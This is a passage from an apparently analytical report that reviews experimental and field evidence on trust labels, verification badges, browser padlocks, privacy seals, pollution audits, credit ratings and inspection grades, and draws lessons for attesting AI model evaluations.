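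All the images were genuine stock or editorial photographs, so the experiment can show that labels raise trust, but not that they help people tell good sources from bad ones. Less trusted outlets gained slightly more from the labels. Trattner and colleagues present this as an opportunity for such outlets, but it benefits careless outlets as well as those that don't deserve their poor reputation. The labels explained only about 2% of the variation in each person's trust ratings, and the effects may be smaller in practice because the mock-ups displayed the labels prominently, as the researchers acknowledge.

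### Labels on AI-generated images

Unlike a provenance label, which is an assurance about a picture's origin, an AI label is a warning. The two are connected because Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn have adopted the C2PA standard to help identify AI images. An AI label indicates how someone made a picture but, like an attestation, does not show whether the accompanying claim is true.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, varied the truth of a claim separately from the origin of the image shown with it. They showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union and asked them to judge whether each claim was true. Half the claims were true and half the images were AI-generated, and the posts covered every combination. One group saw no labels. A second saw a correct label on every AI image. For a third group, one in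 three posts was mislabelled, so that some AI images had no label and some real photographs had one.

The labels helped participants reject false claims illustrated with AI images, which they did 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% of the time without one. But people who saw labels were more likely to reject true claims illustrated with AI images and to believe false claims illustrated with human-made ones. For true claims with human-made images, the labels made no measurable difference.

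Taken together, the labels made people slightly worse at separating true claims from false ones. On a standard measure of this ability, where guessing scores zero, the average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. The drop was very small and only just statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that the labels produced no overall improvement. People did not become less confident, and those who saw mislabelled posts followed the wrong labels too.

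Koltermann (2026), in *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth*, quotes Höltervennhoff's explanation that labels make people "more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate". The paper's own results fit a slightly different explanation. People who saw labels were not measurably more or less likely to call posts false in general than people who didn't. The labels seem to have made people more suspicious of labelled posts and less suspicious of unlabelled ones, without making them much more suspicious overall.

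This habit may be reasonable outside the experiment. Half of the AI images in the experiment accompanied true claims, so the label carried no information about truth, but it may carry some on real social media. When Höltervennhoff and colleagues searched fact-checking sites for true claims illustrated with AI images, they found too few and had to rewrite the captions of false ones to get enough. This shortage is weak evidence, because such sites mostly collect false claims. Still, a participant who had learned to associate AI images with hoaxes would have done badly in the experiment and perhaps quite well on real social media. The habit will become less useful as more people use AI for ordinary illustrations.

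Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, compared two labels for AI images. They asked 877 German Instagram users whether the events in twelve posts had happened. Some participants saw the label "AI-generated" on three of the six AI images, others saw "Misleading", and a control group saw no labels. Each label reduced belief in the pictured event by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no detectable difference between the two. Participants apparently took "AI-generated" as a warning that the event might not have happened, although the label only describes how the image was made. This inference was usually correct here, because the AI images came from a fact-checking service's reports.

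### What people infer from a missing mark

A mark on some items can also change how people judge unmarked ones. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) studied this with warnings on political headlines. If fact-checkers tag some false headlines, a reader may assume that they have checked the untagged ones and found them accurate. The paper uses Bayes' theorem to show that this inference is correct in principle. A headline without a warning may have passed a check, so the lack of a warning should raise the reader's estimate of its accuracy at least a little.

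In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines. Some participants saw half of the false headlines tagged "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", a label Facebook had recently introduced. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the tagged false headlines an average accuracy score of 0.187, compared with 0.220 for false headlines in a group that saw no tags. But they gave the untagged false headlines 0.229. This unintended increase was about a quarter as large as the intended decrease. Of the participants asked about untagged headlines, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified them.

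The second experiment used a more conspicuous warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture, and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. Without any stamps, they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When three-quarters of the false headlines were stamped, they would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped ones and 36.2% of the unstamped ones.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of when the warnings do more good than harm. At the experiment's coverage, people would have shared about 21% of all false headlines, well below 29.8%. If the sharing rates for stamped and unstamped false headlines stayed the same while coverage fell, the benefit would disappear once fact-checkers stamped fewer than about 32% of false headlines. The break-even point may be lower, because participants had been told that Snopes, a fact-checking site, had checked 75%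 of the headlines. People who knew that it checked only a few would have less reason to take a missing stamp as a sign that a headline was true.

A third group saw "TRUE" stamps on most of the accurate headlines as well. This removed the effect, as Pennycook and colleagues had predicted, because readers could now tell that an unstamped headline was unchecked. The effect even reversed slightly, and people became less willing to share unstamped headlines than they were when no headlines had stamps. Honest photographers whose cameras do not sign pictures could face a similar disadvantage if most of their competitors' cameras do.

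Pawelczyk and colleagues found that labels raised belief in unlabelled images by 0.019 on their scale, a fifth of the labels' direct effect. The increase was clearer for genuine photographs (0.024) than for unlabelled AI images (0.011, not statistically significant), though the experiment was too small to establish that the two differ. If the difference is real, much of the increase came from people believing genuine photographs slightly more. Feng and colleagues found a similar effect with provenance icons. Participants trusted the same posts with normal icons 0.08 points more when other posts in the feed had problem icons.

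If a public register of AI models lists only those that failed an attested test, a buyer may assume that every other model passed. Listing each model as "passed", "failed" or "not tested" would remove that ambiguity, as the "TRUE" stamps did.

### Verified badges on Twitter

*Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?* (Vaidya, Votipka and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence that people can distinguish authenticity from truth. At the time, Twitter gave a blue badge to well-known accounts after confirming who owned them, but did not check what the owners wrote.

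The researchers ran one experiment with 748 Americans in 2017 and a larger one with 2,041 in 2018. In the larger experiment, each person read one made-up tweet, such as a restaurant review or a warning about bacteria in soda fountains, from an unfamiliar account. The account had a blue badge, the words "Verified account", or neither. Participants then said whether they would be more or less likely to act on the tweet, for example by eating at the restaurant.

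The badge made no significant difference. Among people who saw it, 53.1% said they were more likely to act as the tweet suggested, compared with 53.8% of those who saw the words and 51.2% of those who saw neither. The badge had no effect on willingness to share the tweet either, and the 2017 experiment had given the same result. About 57% of participants could later say with at least some confidence whether their tweet had come with a verification mark, and those who had noticed reacted no differently. Asked to explain their answers, 70.7% of people mentioned the content of the tweet and only 1.4% mentioned verification.

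A null result from two experiments of this size is fairly persuasive, but it doesn't rule out effects that would matter on a platform with hundreds of millions of users. The estimated odds of acting on the tweet were 1.07 times as high with the badge, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.88 to 1.31. Adding "MD" to the name of an account that tweeted about coffee and heart disease made no clear difference either, so participants may have been ignoring information about the source altogether. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about how they would read a badge they cared about.

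Attention probably explains much of the contrast with the provenance experiments. Vaidya and colleagues avoided mentioning verification before people responded. After they drew attention to it, 45.4% of participants mentioned it in their explanations, though some may have been giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Feng's participants saw a picture guide to the icons and then rated posts they had already rated without the icons, which made the purpose of the exercise fairly obvious. An official who must record whether an attestation is valid will notice it, and so is closer to Feng's participants in this respect.

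*I can say I'm John Travolta . . . but I'm not John Travolta* (Powers, Gravel and colleagues, 2024) describes how Twitter, now called X, later switched to an open and less rigorous process for granting the badge. On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, partly because of the badge. (The fine also covered X's advertising records and researchers' access to its data.) The Commission found that the blue checkmark deceived users, since anyone could pay to become "verified" without X meaningfully checking who was behind the account. The Act doesn't require platforms to verify their users, but it forbids them to claim falsely that they have.

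The Commission's decision is compatible with the experiments because the two address different questions. Vaidya and colleagues tested whether people wrongly infer that a tweet is true because the account is authentic. The Commission objected that the badge no longer showed that the account was authentic. A reader who understood the old badge, and inferred nothing from it about truth, could therefore still mistake an impostor for the real person. The decision is a legal finding about the badge's design and does not measure how many people the badge misled.

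The meaning of an AI attestation could change in the same way if whoever keeps the list of approved models relaxed the criteria without changing the wording. Teaching people to read the mark more carefully would not help, because the mark would look the same.

### How far results from lay readers apply to institutions

Participants in the experiments on labels and badges were paid a small fee to judge posts online. An agency buying an AI system has weeks to decide, staff who can look up what a mark means, and managers who will have to answer for a bad choice. The experiments therefore give no estimate of how often such an agency would accept an attestation and cancel its own assessment.

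These findings apply, with some caution, to individuals inside an agency. A busy official who sees the word "invalid" for the first time has roughly the information that Feng's participants had, and might misread it in the same way. If colleagues review the decision, somebody may correct the mistake. But if the official designs a form with a box for "valid attestation" and none for what the attestation covers, the mistake will recur with every later applicant.

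A mark may also change people's opinions without changing their decisions. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. Half saw a note saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and reduced interest in the policy, but had no detectable effect on support for it. If marks behave similarly in offices, an attestation could raise an official's opinion of a product without changing what the official does about it. Trattner's trust ratings therefore can't show that anyone would skip a check.

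The implied truth effect probably carries over to experts better than the other results from the public, since it follows from sound reasoning about an ambiguous signal. Experts who lacked the same information would make the same inference. An agency can remove the ambiguity by asking what the person who issued the mark checked, which someone scrolling through headlines can't easily do.

### Surrogation among managers

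Accounting researchers have run experiments on surrogation that are closer to the way organisations work. If a company that wants satisfied customers tracks survey scores, for example, a manager who surrogates will pursue higher scores even when customers are clearly no happier.

In *Lost in Translation* (2012), Choi, Hecht and Tayler had people play managers whose pay depended on how well they carried out a strategy. Those paid on a single measure of the strategic goal surrogated more than those paid on several measures of the same goal. Seeing several imperfect measures makes it harder to forget that none of them is the goal itself. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), by the same researchers, found that people surrogated less if they had helped to choose the strategy.

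Later work suggests that money is not the only cause of surrogation. *Surrogation Fundamentals* (Black and colleagues, 2022) found some even when nobody's pay depended on the measure. *Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation through Narrative Reporting* (Bentley, 2019) tested another remedy and found that people surrogated less when they could add a written explanation to their numbers.

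These remedies suggest that an agency could ask for several kinds of evidence about a model instead of one attested score. The staff who will rely on an attestation could write down what they want to know about the model before anyone chooses a test. The evaluator could attach a page of reservations, which would partly make up for a proof being only valid or invalid.

How well they would work is uncertain. A manager tries to raise a performance measure that usually moves up and down over time, whereas a buyer receives a finished attestation once and decides whether to accept it. An official whose target is the number of applications processed is more like the manager, because a valid attestation lets the official close a file quickly. None of these experiments tested whether people treat a measure differently when it comes with a proof of its correctness than when it is taken on trust. They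 support the general claim that people in organisations confuse measures with goals, but do not show whether cryptography makes this more likely.

### Automation bias among professionals

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence contradicts it. It is relevant here because the people in these experiments are often trained professionals working in their own field.

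Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

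People who are sometimes misled by advice may still do better with it than without it. Goddard and colleagues (2014), in *Automation bias: Empirical results assessing influencing factors*, had 26 British family doctors prescribe for 20 imaginary patients, first alone and then with computer advice that was right 70% of the time. After seeing the advice, the doctors replaced a wrong prescription with a right one in 13.1% of cases and did the reverse in 5.2%, so their accuracy rose by about eight percentage points. An institution that relies on attestations could likewise make some new mistakes but fewer mistakes overall.

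Telling professionals that they are accountable may not be enough to make them check. Mosier and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*, tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that accountability imposed by the experimenters had little effect. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation were more likely to compare it with other instruments, and made fewer errors. Those pilots may already have been more careful, so the study does not show that an agency could produce the same habit by instruction.

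These experiments are only partly comparable to attestation. The radiologists and doctors received advice on the question they had to decide, and the advice was sometimes false, whereas a sound attestation is true but covers a narrower question. A closer test would give radiologists the same suggestions with and without a valid proof that an approved program had produced them, and count how many wrong suggestions they accepted in each case. The proof would not show whether a particular suggestion was right, so any increase in wrong suggestions accepted with the proof would measure misplaced reliance.

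## Field data on certification schemes

In a working certification scheme, firms can gain from a mark they don't deserve, and they have years to find the cheapest way to get one. Participants in experiments on labels or badges have no such incentive. Several schemes have run long enough for researchers to compare what the mark implied with what happened later. Only the two browser marks, the padlock and the company name once shown beside it, rely on cryptography, but the incentives in the other schemes resemble those that AI developers and their evaluators would face.

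### The browser padlock

Since the 1990s, browsers have shown a padlock beside the address of a site that uses HTTPS, the encrypted version of the protocol that carries web pages. The padlock means that outsiders on the network cannot read or alter the traffic, and that a certificate authority has confirmed that whoever runs the site controls its domain name. It does not show whether the operator is honest. If a thief registers mybank-login.com and puts a copy of a bank's website there, the certificate is still correct, because the thief controls that domain.

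The browser padlock means only that the connection is secure, but few people read it that way. In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark asked 1,880 American Chrome users what the padlock meant. Only 11% chose connection security and nothing else. Another 59% chose it along with other meanings, and 30% chose only meanings the padlock does not have. The test was strict, because anyone who also ticked the vague statement that the website was secure counted as overconfident. Even so, 51% thought the padlock meant it was safe to enter data on the site, a mistake that thieves can exploit. In Britain, Carroll reports in *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?* that only 5% of adults understood it.

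Von Zezschwitz and colleagues also showed respondents an unfamiliar online shop. 74% expected to go ahead with their order when the address bar showed a padlock, compared with 50% when it showed no icon. Among people who mentioned the padlock when explaining their judgement, 88% of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it. The purchase was imaginary, but misunderstanding the padlock seems to have increased trust.

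Phishers, who build fake sites to steal passwords, at first rarely used certificates. The table compares their use of HTTPS with that of the web overall. The figures for 2016 and 2017 come from the *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2018) by the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association. Those for 2020 come from the APWG press release *Phishing Attacks Double in 2020 and October Shatters All-Time Monthly Records*, and those for 2023 come from Google's Chromium Blog post *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023).

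| Date | Phishing sites with HTTPS | Web in general with HTTPS | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2016 | Under 5% | 45% | Over 9 |
| End of 2017 | Nearly a third | Two-thirds | About 2 |
| End of 2020 | 84% | 66.8% | 0.8 |
| 2023 | Nearly all | Over 95% | About 1 |

The last column is roughly the ratio from the earlier worked example, applied to honest and dishonest sites. At the end of 2016, a padlock multiplied the odds that a site was honest by about nine, but by 2023 it made no difference to them. The 0.8 for 2020 is probably too low, because that row counts each website once, while the other rows count page loads, and busy sites tended to adopt encryption earlier.

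People who took the browser padlock as a sign of honesty in 2016 were therefore wrong about what it certified, but right to find it somewhat reassuring. By 2020 the certificates were just as valid, but the padlock had become worthless as a clue to honesty. Anyone who had checked only once whether padlocked sites tended to be honest would have gone on trusting it.

Some of the change came from honest sites adopting encryption, which meant that more of the sites criminals hacked already had certificates. But APWG's 2018 report notes that nearly three-quarters of the encrypted phishing sites aimed at two popular brands were on domains the criminals had registered themselves, compared with slightly less than half of phishing sites overall. A phishing page works without a certificate, so these criminals presumably wanted the padlock, and perhaps also wanted to avoid the warnings that browsers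 had begun to show on unencrypted sites. When the encrypted share of phishing sites reached 58% in early 2019, PhishLabs, the security firm that supplied the figures, mentioned those warnings and the supply of free certificates, according to APWG.

Recent data suggest that certificates have not regained their value as a sign that a site is legitimate. *PhiShark2026* (Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues, 2026) describes valid and often free certificates as routine on phishing pages. In Denmark, *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains* (Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) found certificates for 35% of phishing domains, 43% of little-visited ordinary domains and 88% of popular ones. The database searched may have missed some certificates, which would explain why the phishing figure is so much lower than APWG's. The Danish study found no single certificate or domain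 feature that reliably separated phishing sites from ordinary ones.

The scheme was still a great success when judged by what it certified. In 2013, 14% of the million most popular sites supported HTTPS. Ten years later, HTTPS protected over 95% of the pages that people loaded in Chrome on Windows. The browser checks each certificate and warns the user if something is wrong, so this protection doesn't depend on anyone understanding an icon.

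### Company names in the address bar

Extended Validation (EV) certificates were meant to certify something closer to what people wanted to know. A certificate authority charged a higher fee and tied the domain to a legal entity after days or weeks of checks. Browsers then displayed the company's name beside the padlock.

Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, tested whether people used the company name displayed in Chrome. In January 2019, Google hid the name from a random 1% of Chrome users and compared them with another 1% who could still see it, with millions of people in each group. If users relied on the name, those who couldn't see it should have been more reluctant to type in their details.

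Chrome users were no less likely to submit forms when the browser hid the company name from a site's extended validation (EV) certificate. The rate was 43.45% with the name and 43.49% without it. When Chrome offered to fill in a credit card number, people accepted 55.5% of the time with the name and 55.9% without. Time spent on pages and the number of files downloaded did not differ measurably either. People who could see the name did open the browser's site information panel more often (on 0.25% of page loads, compared with 0.02%), but some of those clicks may have been accidents, because the name made the button larger. Of the 20 most visited EV sites, one had significantly fewer visits from people who couldn't see the name, after a correction for the number of comparisons.

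All the sites in this experiment were genuine and had the right address, so the results apply to a fake that is perfect except for its missing company name. On a site with a strange address, the missing name might still have made some people suspicious, but the surveys in the same paper give little reason to expect this. When 1,180 Americans looked at a Google login page whose address belonged to tinyurl.com, 85% identified the site as Google. The researchers tried seven ways of displaying the address, and none significantly changed how comfortable people felt about logging in.

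The stricter check also had a weakness. One researcher registered a company called "Stripe, Inc." in a different US state from the well-known payments firm and got an EV certificate that correctly stated the new company's name.

Many people read too much into the padlock, and hardly anyone used the company name. A stricter check gives little protection to people who don't notice when its mark is missing. Thompson and colleagues recommend that browsers rely on active warnings when something is suspicious. Similarly, a hospital could set its software to refuse any model without a valid attestation, which would be safer than expecting a nurse to notice a missing icon.

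In May 2023, Google announced that it would replace Chrome's padlock with a neutral settings icon from September. Its post on the Chromium Blog gave two main reasons for the change, which were that encryption had become normal and that people still took the padlock to mean a site was trustworthy, even after a redesign in 2016. Chrome kept checking certificates and warning users about unencrypted sites, but it no longer showed the icon that encouraged them to treat attestation as a substitute for judging a site. The announcement came before the change, so it has no figures on whether fewer people fell for phishing afterwards.

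### Privacy seals and adverse selection

Around 2000, many websites displayed seals from organisations that certified their privacy practices. The best known was TRUSTe. These schemes are a useful precedent for AI because the US Federal Trade Commission endorsed them in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive regulation.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked about half a million popular sites against data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested sites by signing up for their mailing lists and installing their downloads. SiteAdvisor marked down sites that sent large volumes of email or distributed spyware.

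| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which a certification attracts the applicants who least deserve it. A famous and honest shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a site that plans to sell its visitors' email addresses gains a lot if the seal persuades them to enter them. A certifier that checks applicants carefully can refuse the dishonest site or make it change its practices. But when the certifier mostly accepts applicants' own descriptions of themselves, the least honest sites have the strongest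 reason to apply.

Edelman suggests that sites still have a reason to buy an unreliable seal because some users learn slowly and judge it by the sites that held it in earlier years. Otherwise, one would expect users to eventually ignore the seal and sites to stop buying it. The data fit this account. None of TRUSTe's 28 certified sites was untrustworthy in January 1998, but the share rose to 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. However, Edelman had no record of how sites had behaved earlier and had to assume that each had always behaved as it did when SiteAdvisor tested it.

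TRUSTe disputed the conclusion in a 2006 blog post, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. These figures show that TRUSTe did some checking, but they don't measure how its members behaved afterwards. Edelman reports that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required any member to change anything as a result. In 2014, TRUSTe settled FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised.

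Other objections are stronger. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. SiteAdvisor's software can also find more faults on a complicated site than on a simple one. When Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, the link between the seal and bad behaviour was weaker, though still statistically significant. The 3.4% for January 2006 is also well below 5.4%, apparently because it covers all of TRUSTe's members, not just those on the list of popular sites. It is hard to tell whether the gap between sites with and without the seal is a factor of two or rather less, but there is no sign that the seal indicated better behaviour.

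Another objection is that TRUSTe's rules covered privacy policies and did not limit how much email a member sent, so a site could bombard its users and still keep the seal. Edelman answers that users treated the seal as a general sign of good practice. If so, part of the harm came from substitution, because users took a seal that was accurate about the privacy policy as proof that the site was safe.

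BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, required applicants to belong to a local chapter and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Edelman credits this stricter process for the scheme's better result, but that result rests on only three bad sites. Among sites with forms or downloads, BBBOnLine members did worse than other sites in Edelman's regression, by a larger estimated margin than TRUSTe members, though with so few sites the difference was not statistically significant. Careful checking may have worked, but too few firms wanted it or could get through it. The scheme issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and later closed to new ones.

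### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose the checker comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Factories there had to submit pollution audits by private firms, which the factories chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested different rules in a two-year experiment with 473 plants, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2012).

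About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the experimenters changed several things together:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, so a plant could not reward a favourable report.
3. They sent independent engineers to repeat a random selection of the measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.
4. In the second year, they also tied auditors' pay to accuracy.

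Audits under the old system were nearly worthless. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, but Duflo and colleagues found that 59% did. Of every 100 plants, then, 93 passed, and at least 52 of those were over the limit. A plant that passed had at most a 44% chance of being within the limit, compared with 41% for plants overall. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors picked numbers that would pass.

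Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants improved. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly for the plants assigned to them than for the plants that had hired them. They evidently knew how to measure pollution, so incompetence can't explain the false reports.

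The trial introduced the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Random assignment without back-checks might have removed auditors' reason to lie but left them little reason to visit the plant. Back-checks alone might have worked if auditors feared losing their licences more than losing a client.

More checking does not always help, either. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes a companion experiment in which the same four economists worked with the state's regulator to increase official inspections at randomly chosen plants. These plants were more than twice as likely to receive an inspection and a citation, so the programme would have looked successful if judged by the number of inspections completed. But their average emissions did not fall significantly. The regulator had already been using its judgement to send inspectors where it expected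 the worst pollution, and the extra visits found no additional extreme polluters.

### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay, and AAA is the highest grade. The issuer of a bond usually chooses and pays the agency that rates it, much as Gujarat's factories chose their auditors. Ratings differed in how deeply American regulators had written them into law.

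In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission began to let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds. Other rules used ratings to limit what money-market funds could buy. From 2002, a bank needed about $4.00 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home loans, but only $1.60 for $100 of AAA securities backed by such loans. Even a bank that doubted the rating needed $2.40 less capital if it held the securities instead of the loans. The rules therefore kept a high rating valuable to buyers who didn't believe it, whereas a privacy seal loses its value once people stop believing it. Doing careful research didn't lower the amount of capital an investor had to hold.

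The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that the credit rating agency Moody's had given its AAA rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of those it had rated AAA in 2006.

The eventual losses were smaller than these downgrade figures suggest. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, followed privately issued mortgage securities to the end of 2013. Those rated AAA had lost 2.3% on average, and the AAA securities backed by subprime loans had lost less. Ospina and Uhlig conclude that the misrating was modest. Collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which repackaged the riskier slices of mortgage securities, often into new AAA bonds, did far worse. Cordell, Huang and Williams, in *Collateral Damage*, estimated that write-downs on CDOs of this kind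 would reach $420 billion, or 65% of the amount issued. That figure covers all the slices, not just the AAA ones, but ratings seem to have failed worst where the product had the least history.

An overly generous model and the human judgement applied on top of it both inflated CDO credit ratings. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) reports that, in data on 916 CDOs, a leading agency often departed from its own model to make the AAA portion larger. The CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. If the agency had needed to prove that it ran its published model and used the result, it could not have made those adjustments quietly, but the proof would not have corrected the model's assumptions about house prices.

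Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, told every federal agency to remove references to credit ratings from its rules and to substitute its own standards of creditworthiness. Bank regulators responded in two quite different ways:

- For ordinary bonds, a bank must now judge for itself whether the issuer can repay in full and on time. It may look at ratings but may not rely on them alone.
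- For securities backed by pools of loans, regulators replaced ratings with a formula. The formula calculates a capital requirement from the type of loan, how many borrowers are behind on their payments, and which losses the security would absorb.

The change for ordinary bonds requires judgement. The formula is a new proxy, although regulators chose it and others can check its inputs. The law did not stop private investors from using ratings, and many investment funds still write them into their own rules. The effect of section 939A on bank losses is also hard to isolate, because regulators raised capital requirements and rewrote many other rules in the same years.

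Insurance offers a cleaner comparison. Section 939A does not bind state insurance regulators, but in 2009 they had already started replacing ratings for mortgage securities with loss estimates from the investment firms PIMCO and, later, BlackRock. Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking*, found that the new estimates were good measures of risk. But the reform also changed how capital requirements depended on risk, and insurers ended up needing under $4 billion of capital for these holdings instead of about $19 billion. Replacing the discredited ratings moved trust to two other private firms without making the system more cautious, and the change in the formula probably mattered more than the change of firm.

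### Restaurant grades and the vanishing health effect

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and that customers began to respond to differences in hygiene. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness also fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. For years, the scheme was a leading example of a simple public mark that improved health.

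Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined Los Angeles's restaurant grades in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, using more years of hospital data and new data on diseases that doctors must report. They traced the apparent improvement to a salmonella outbreak that had hit southern California especially hard before grading began. As the outbreak subsided, illness fell both in Los Angeles and in nearby places that had not introduced grades. After accounting for the outbreak, they found no convincing evidence that grading had reduced foodborne illness.

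The grades may still have been useful, since many cases of food poisoning never reach a hospital and some customers may value a clean kitchen for its own sake. But the rise in scores is weak evidence of cleaner kitchens, because inspectors knew when a point or two would change a restaurant's grade. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), an earlier study of ten jurisdictions, Ho found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A. In New York, a restaurant's grade was a poor guide to the result of its next inspection, and grading had shifted inspectors' time from serious hazards to repeat visits to settle grades.

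Inconsistent human judgement was part of the problem. In a later experiment in the Seattle area, Ho had pairs of food inspectors visit the same restaurants together and record violations separately. They disagreed about 60% of the time. After four months of joint visits and discussion, inspectors in the programme recorded 17% to 19% more violations than their colleagues and were more consistent with one another. The discussions apparently helped inspectors agree on what deserves a score of, say, 91. An attestation could not do that, though it could prove that an inspector entered a 91 on a given day and never changed it.

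### Randomised workplace inspections

The evidence is stronger for workplace safety inspections in California, where the state's safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury claims fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces and the cost of injuries fell by 26%, with no detectable harm to employment, sales or company survival.

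Random selection matters here because inspectors usually go where accidents have just happened, and accident rates tend to fall after a bad year even without an inspection. The outcome measure was also independent of both the inspector and the mark, since injury claims come from workers and insurers. However, a firm that discouraged its workers from claiming would look safer than it was.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel later found a similar effect in a federal programme (*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, 2023). Each randomly allocated inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. They estimated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many by using machine learning to choose which workplaces to inspect. Inspectors would still have had to use their own judgement at those workplaces.

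A workplace inspector looks at a firm's machines and can order changes or impose a fine. The firm gets no seal to show customers, so it has no reason to seek out a cheap inspection. The inspection also reduces the danger directly, instead of passing information to a third party who may misread it.

### What separates the schemes, and what cryptography would change

Who chooses and pays the checker seems to matter a great deal. The Gujarat trial is the strongest evidence for this, because the same auditors behaved differently under the two systems. But independence isn't enough, since restaurant grades lost much of their meaning even though restaurants didn't choose their inspectors. The schemes with the clearest benefits also had someone check conditions directly, by measuring a chimney's emissions again or walking through a factory. Privacy seals, credit ratings and restaurant grades weren't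 assigned at random, and the schemes differ in so many ways that any ranking of these features would be a guess.

Cryptography could address some of these failures. TRUSTe could not have claimed credit for reviews it never carried out if each review had to leave a signed and dated record. A verifiable random draw could prove that nobody had chosen a friendly auditor for a favoured factory. Meters that sign their readings would have made it much harder for Gujarat's auditors to report false readings just below the limit.

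Local officials in China used to have the means and motive to report cleaner air than they had measured. The national government then automated the monitoring stations and had them send their readings directly to it. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu, 2022) compares reports from just before and just after the change in hundreds of places. Reported levels of a common type of particle rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. People also searched online more often for face masks and air filters, so the more accurate figures seem to have changed their behaviour. This is perhaps the best field evidence that records that are harder to fake improve decisions, although the stations relied more on automation and central control than on cryptography.

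In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into the air intakes of the same monitors to lower their readings. A signature on those readings would have been valid, since the monitors correctly measured the air that reached them, and someone had to visit the station to find the gauze.

An AI developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator is much like a factory under Gujarat's old system. Even an evaluator that must attest to its test runs can win repeat business by picking an easy test. A regulator could adopt the reforms tested in Gujarat by assigning evaluators at random, paying them centrally, and sending a second evaluator with fresh questions to a sample of developers. Attestation would make these back-checks more reliable because it can confirm that the second evaluator is testing the same model as the first.

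## Case records of institutions that relied on a certificate or a technical record

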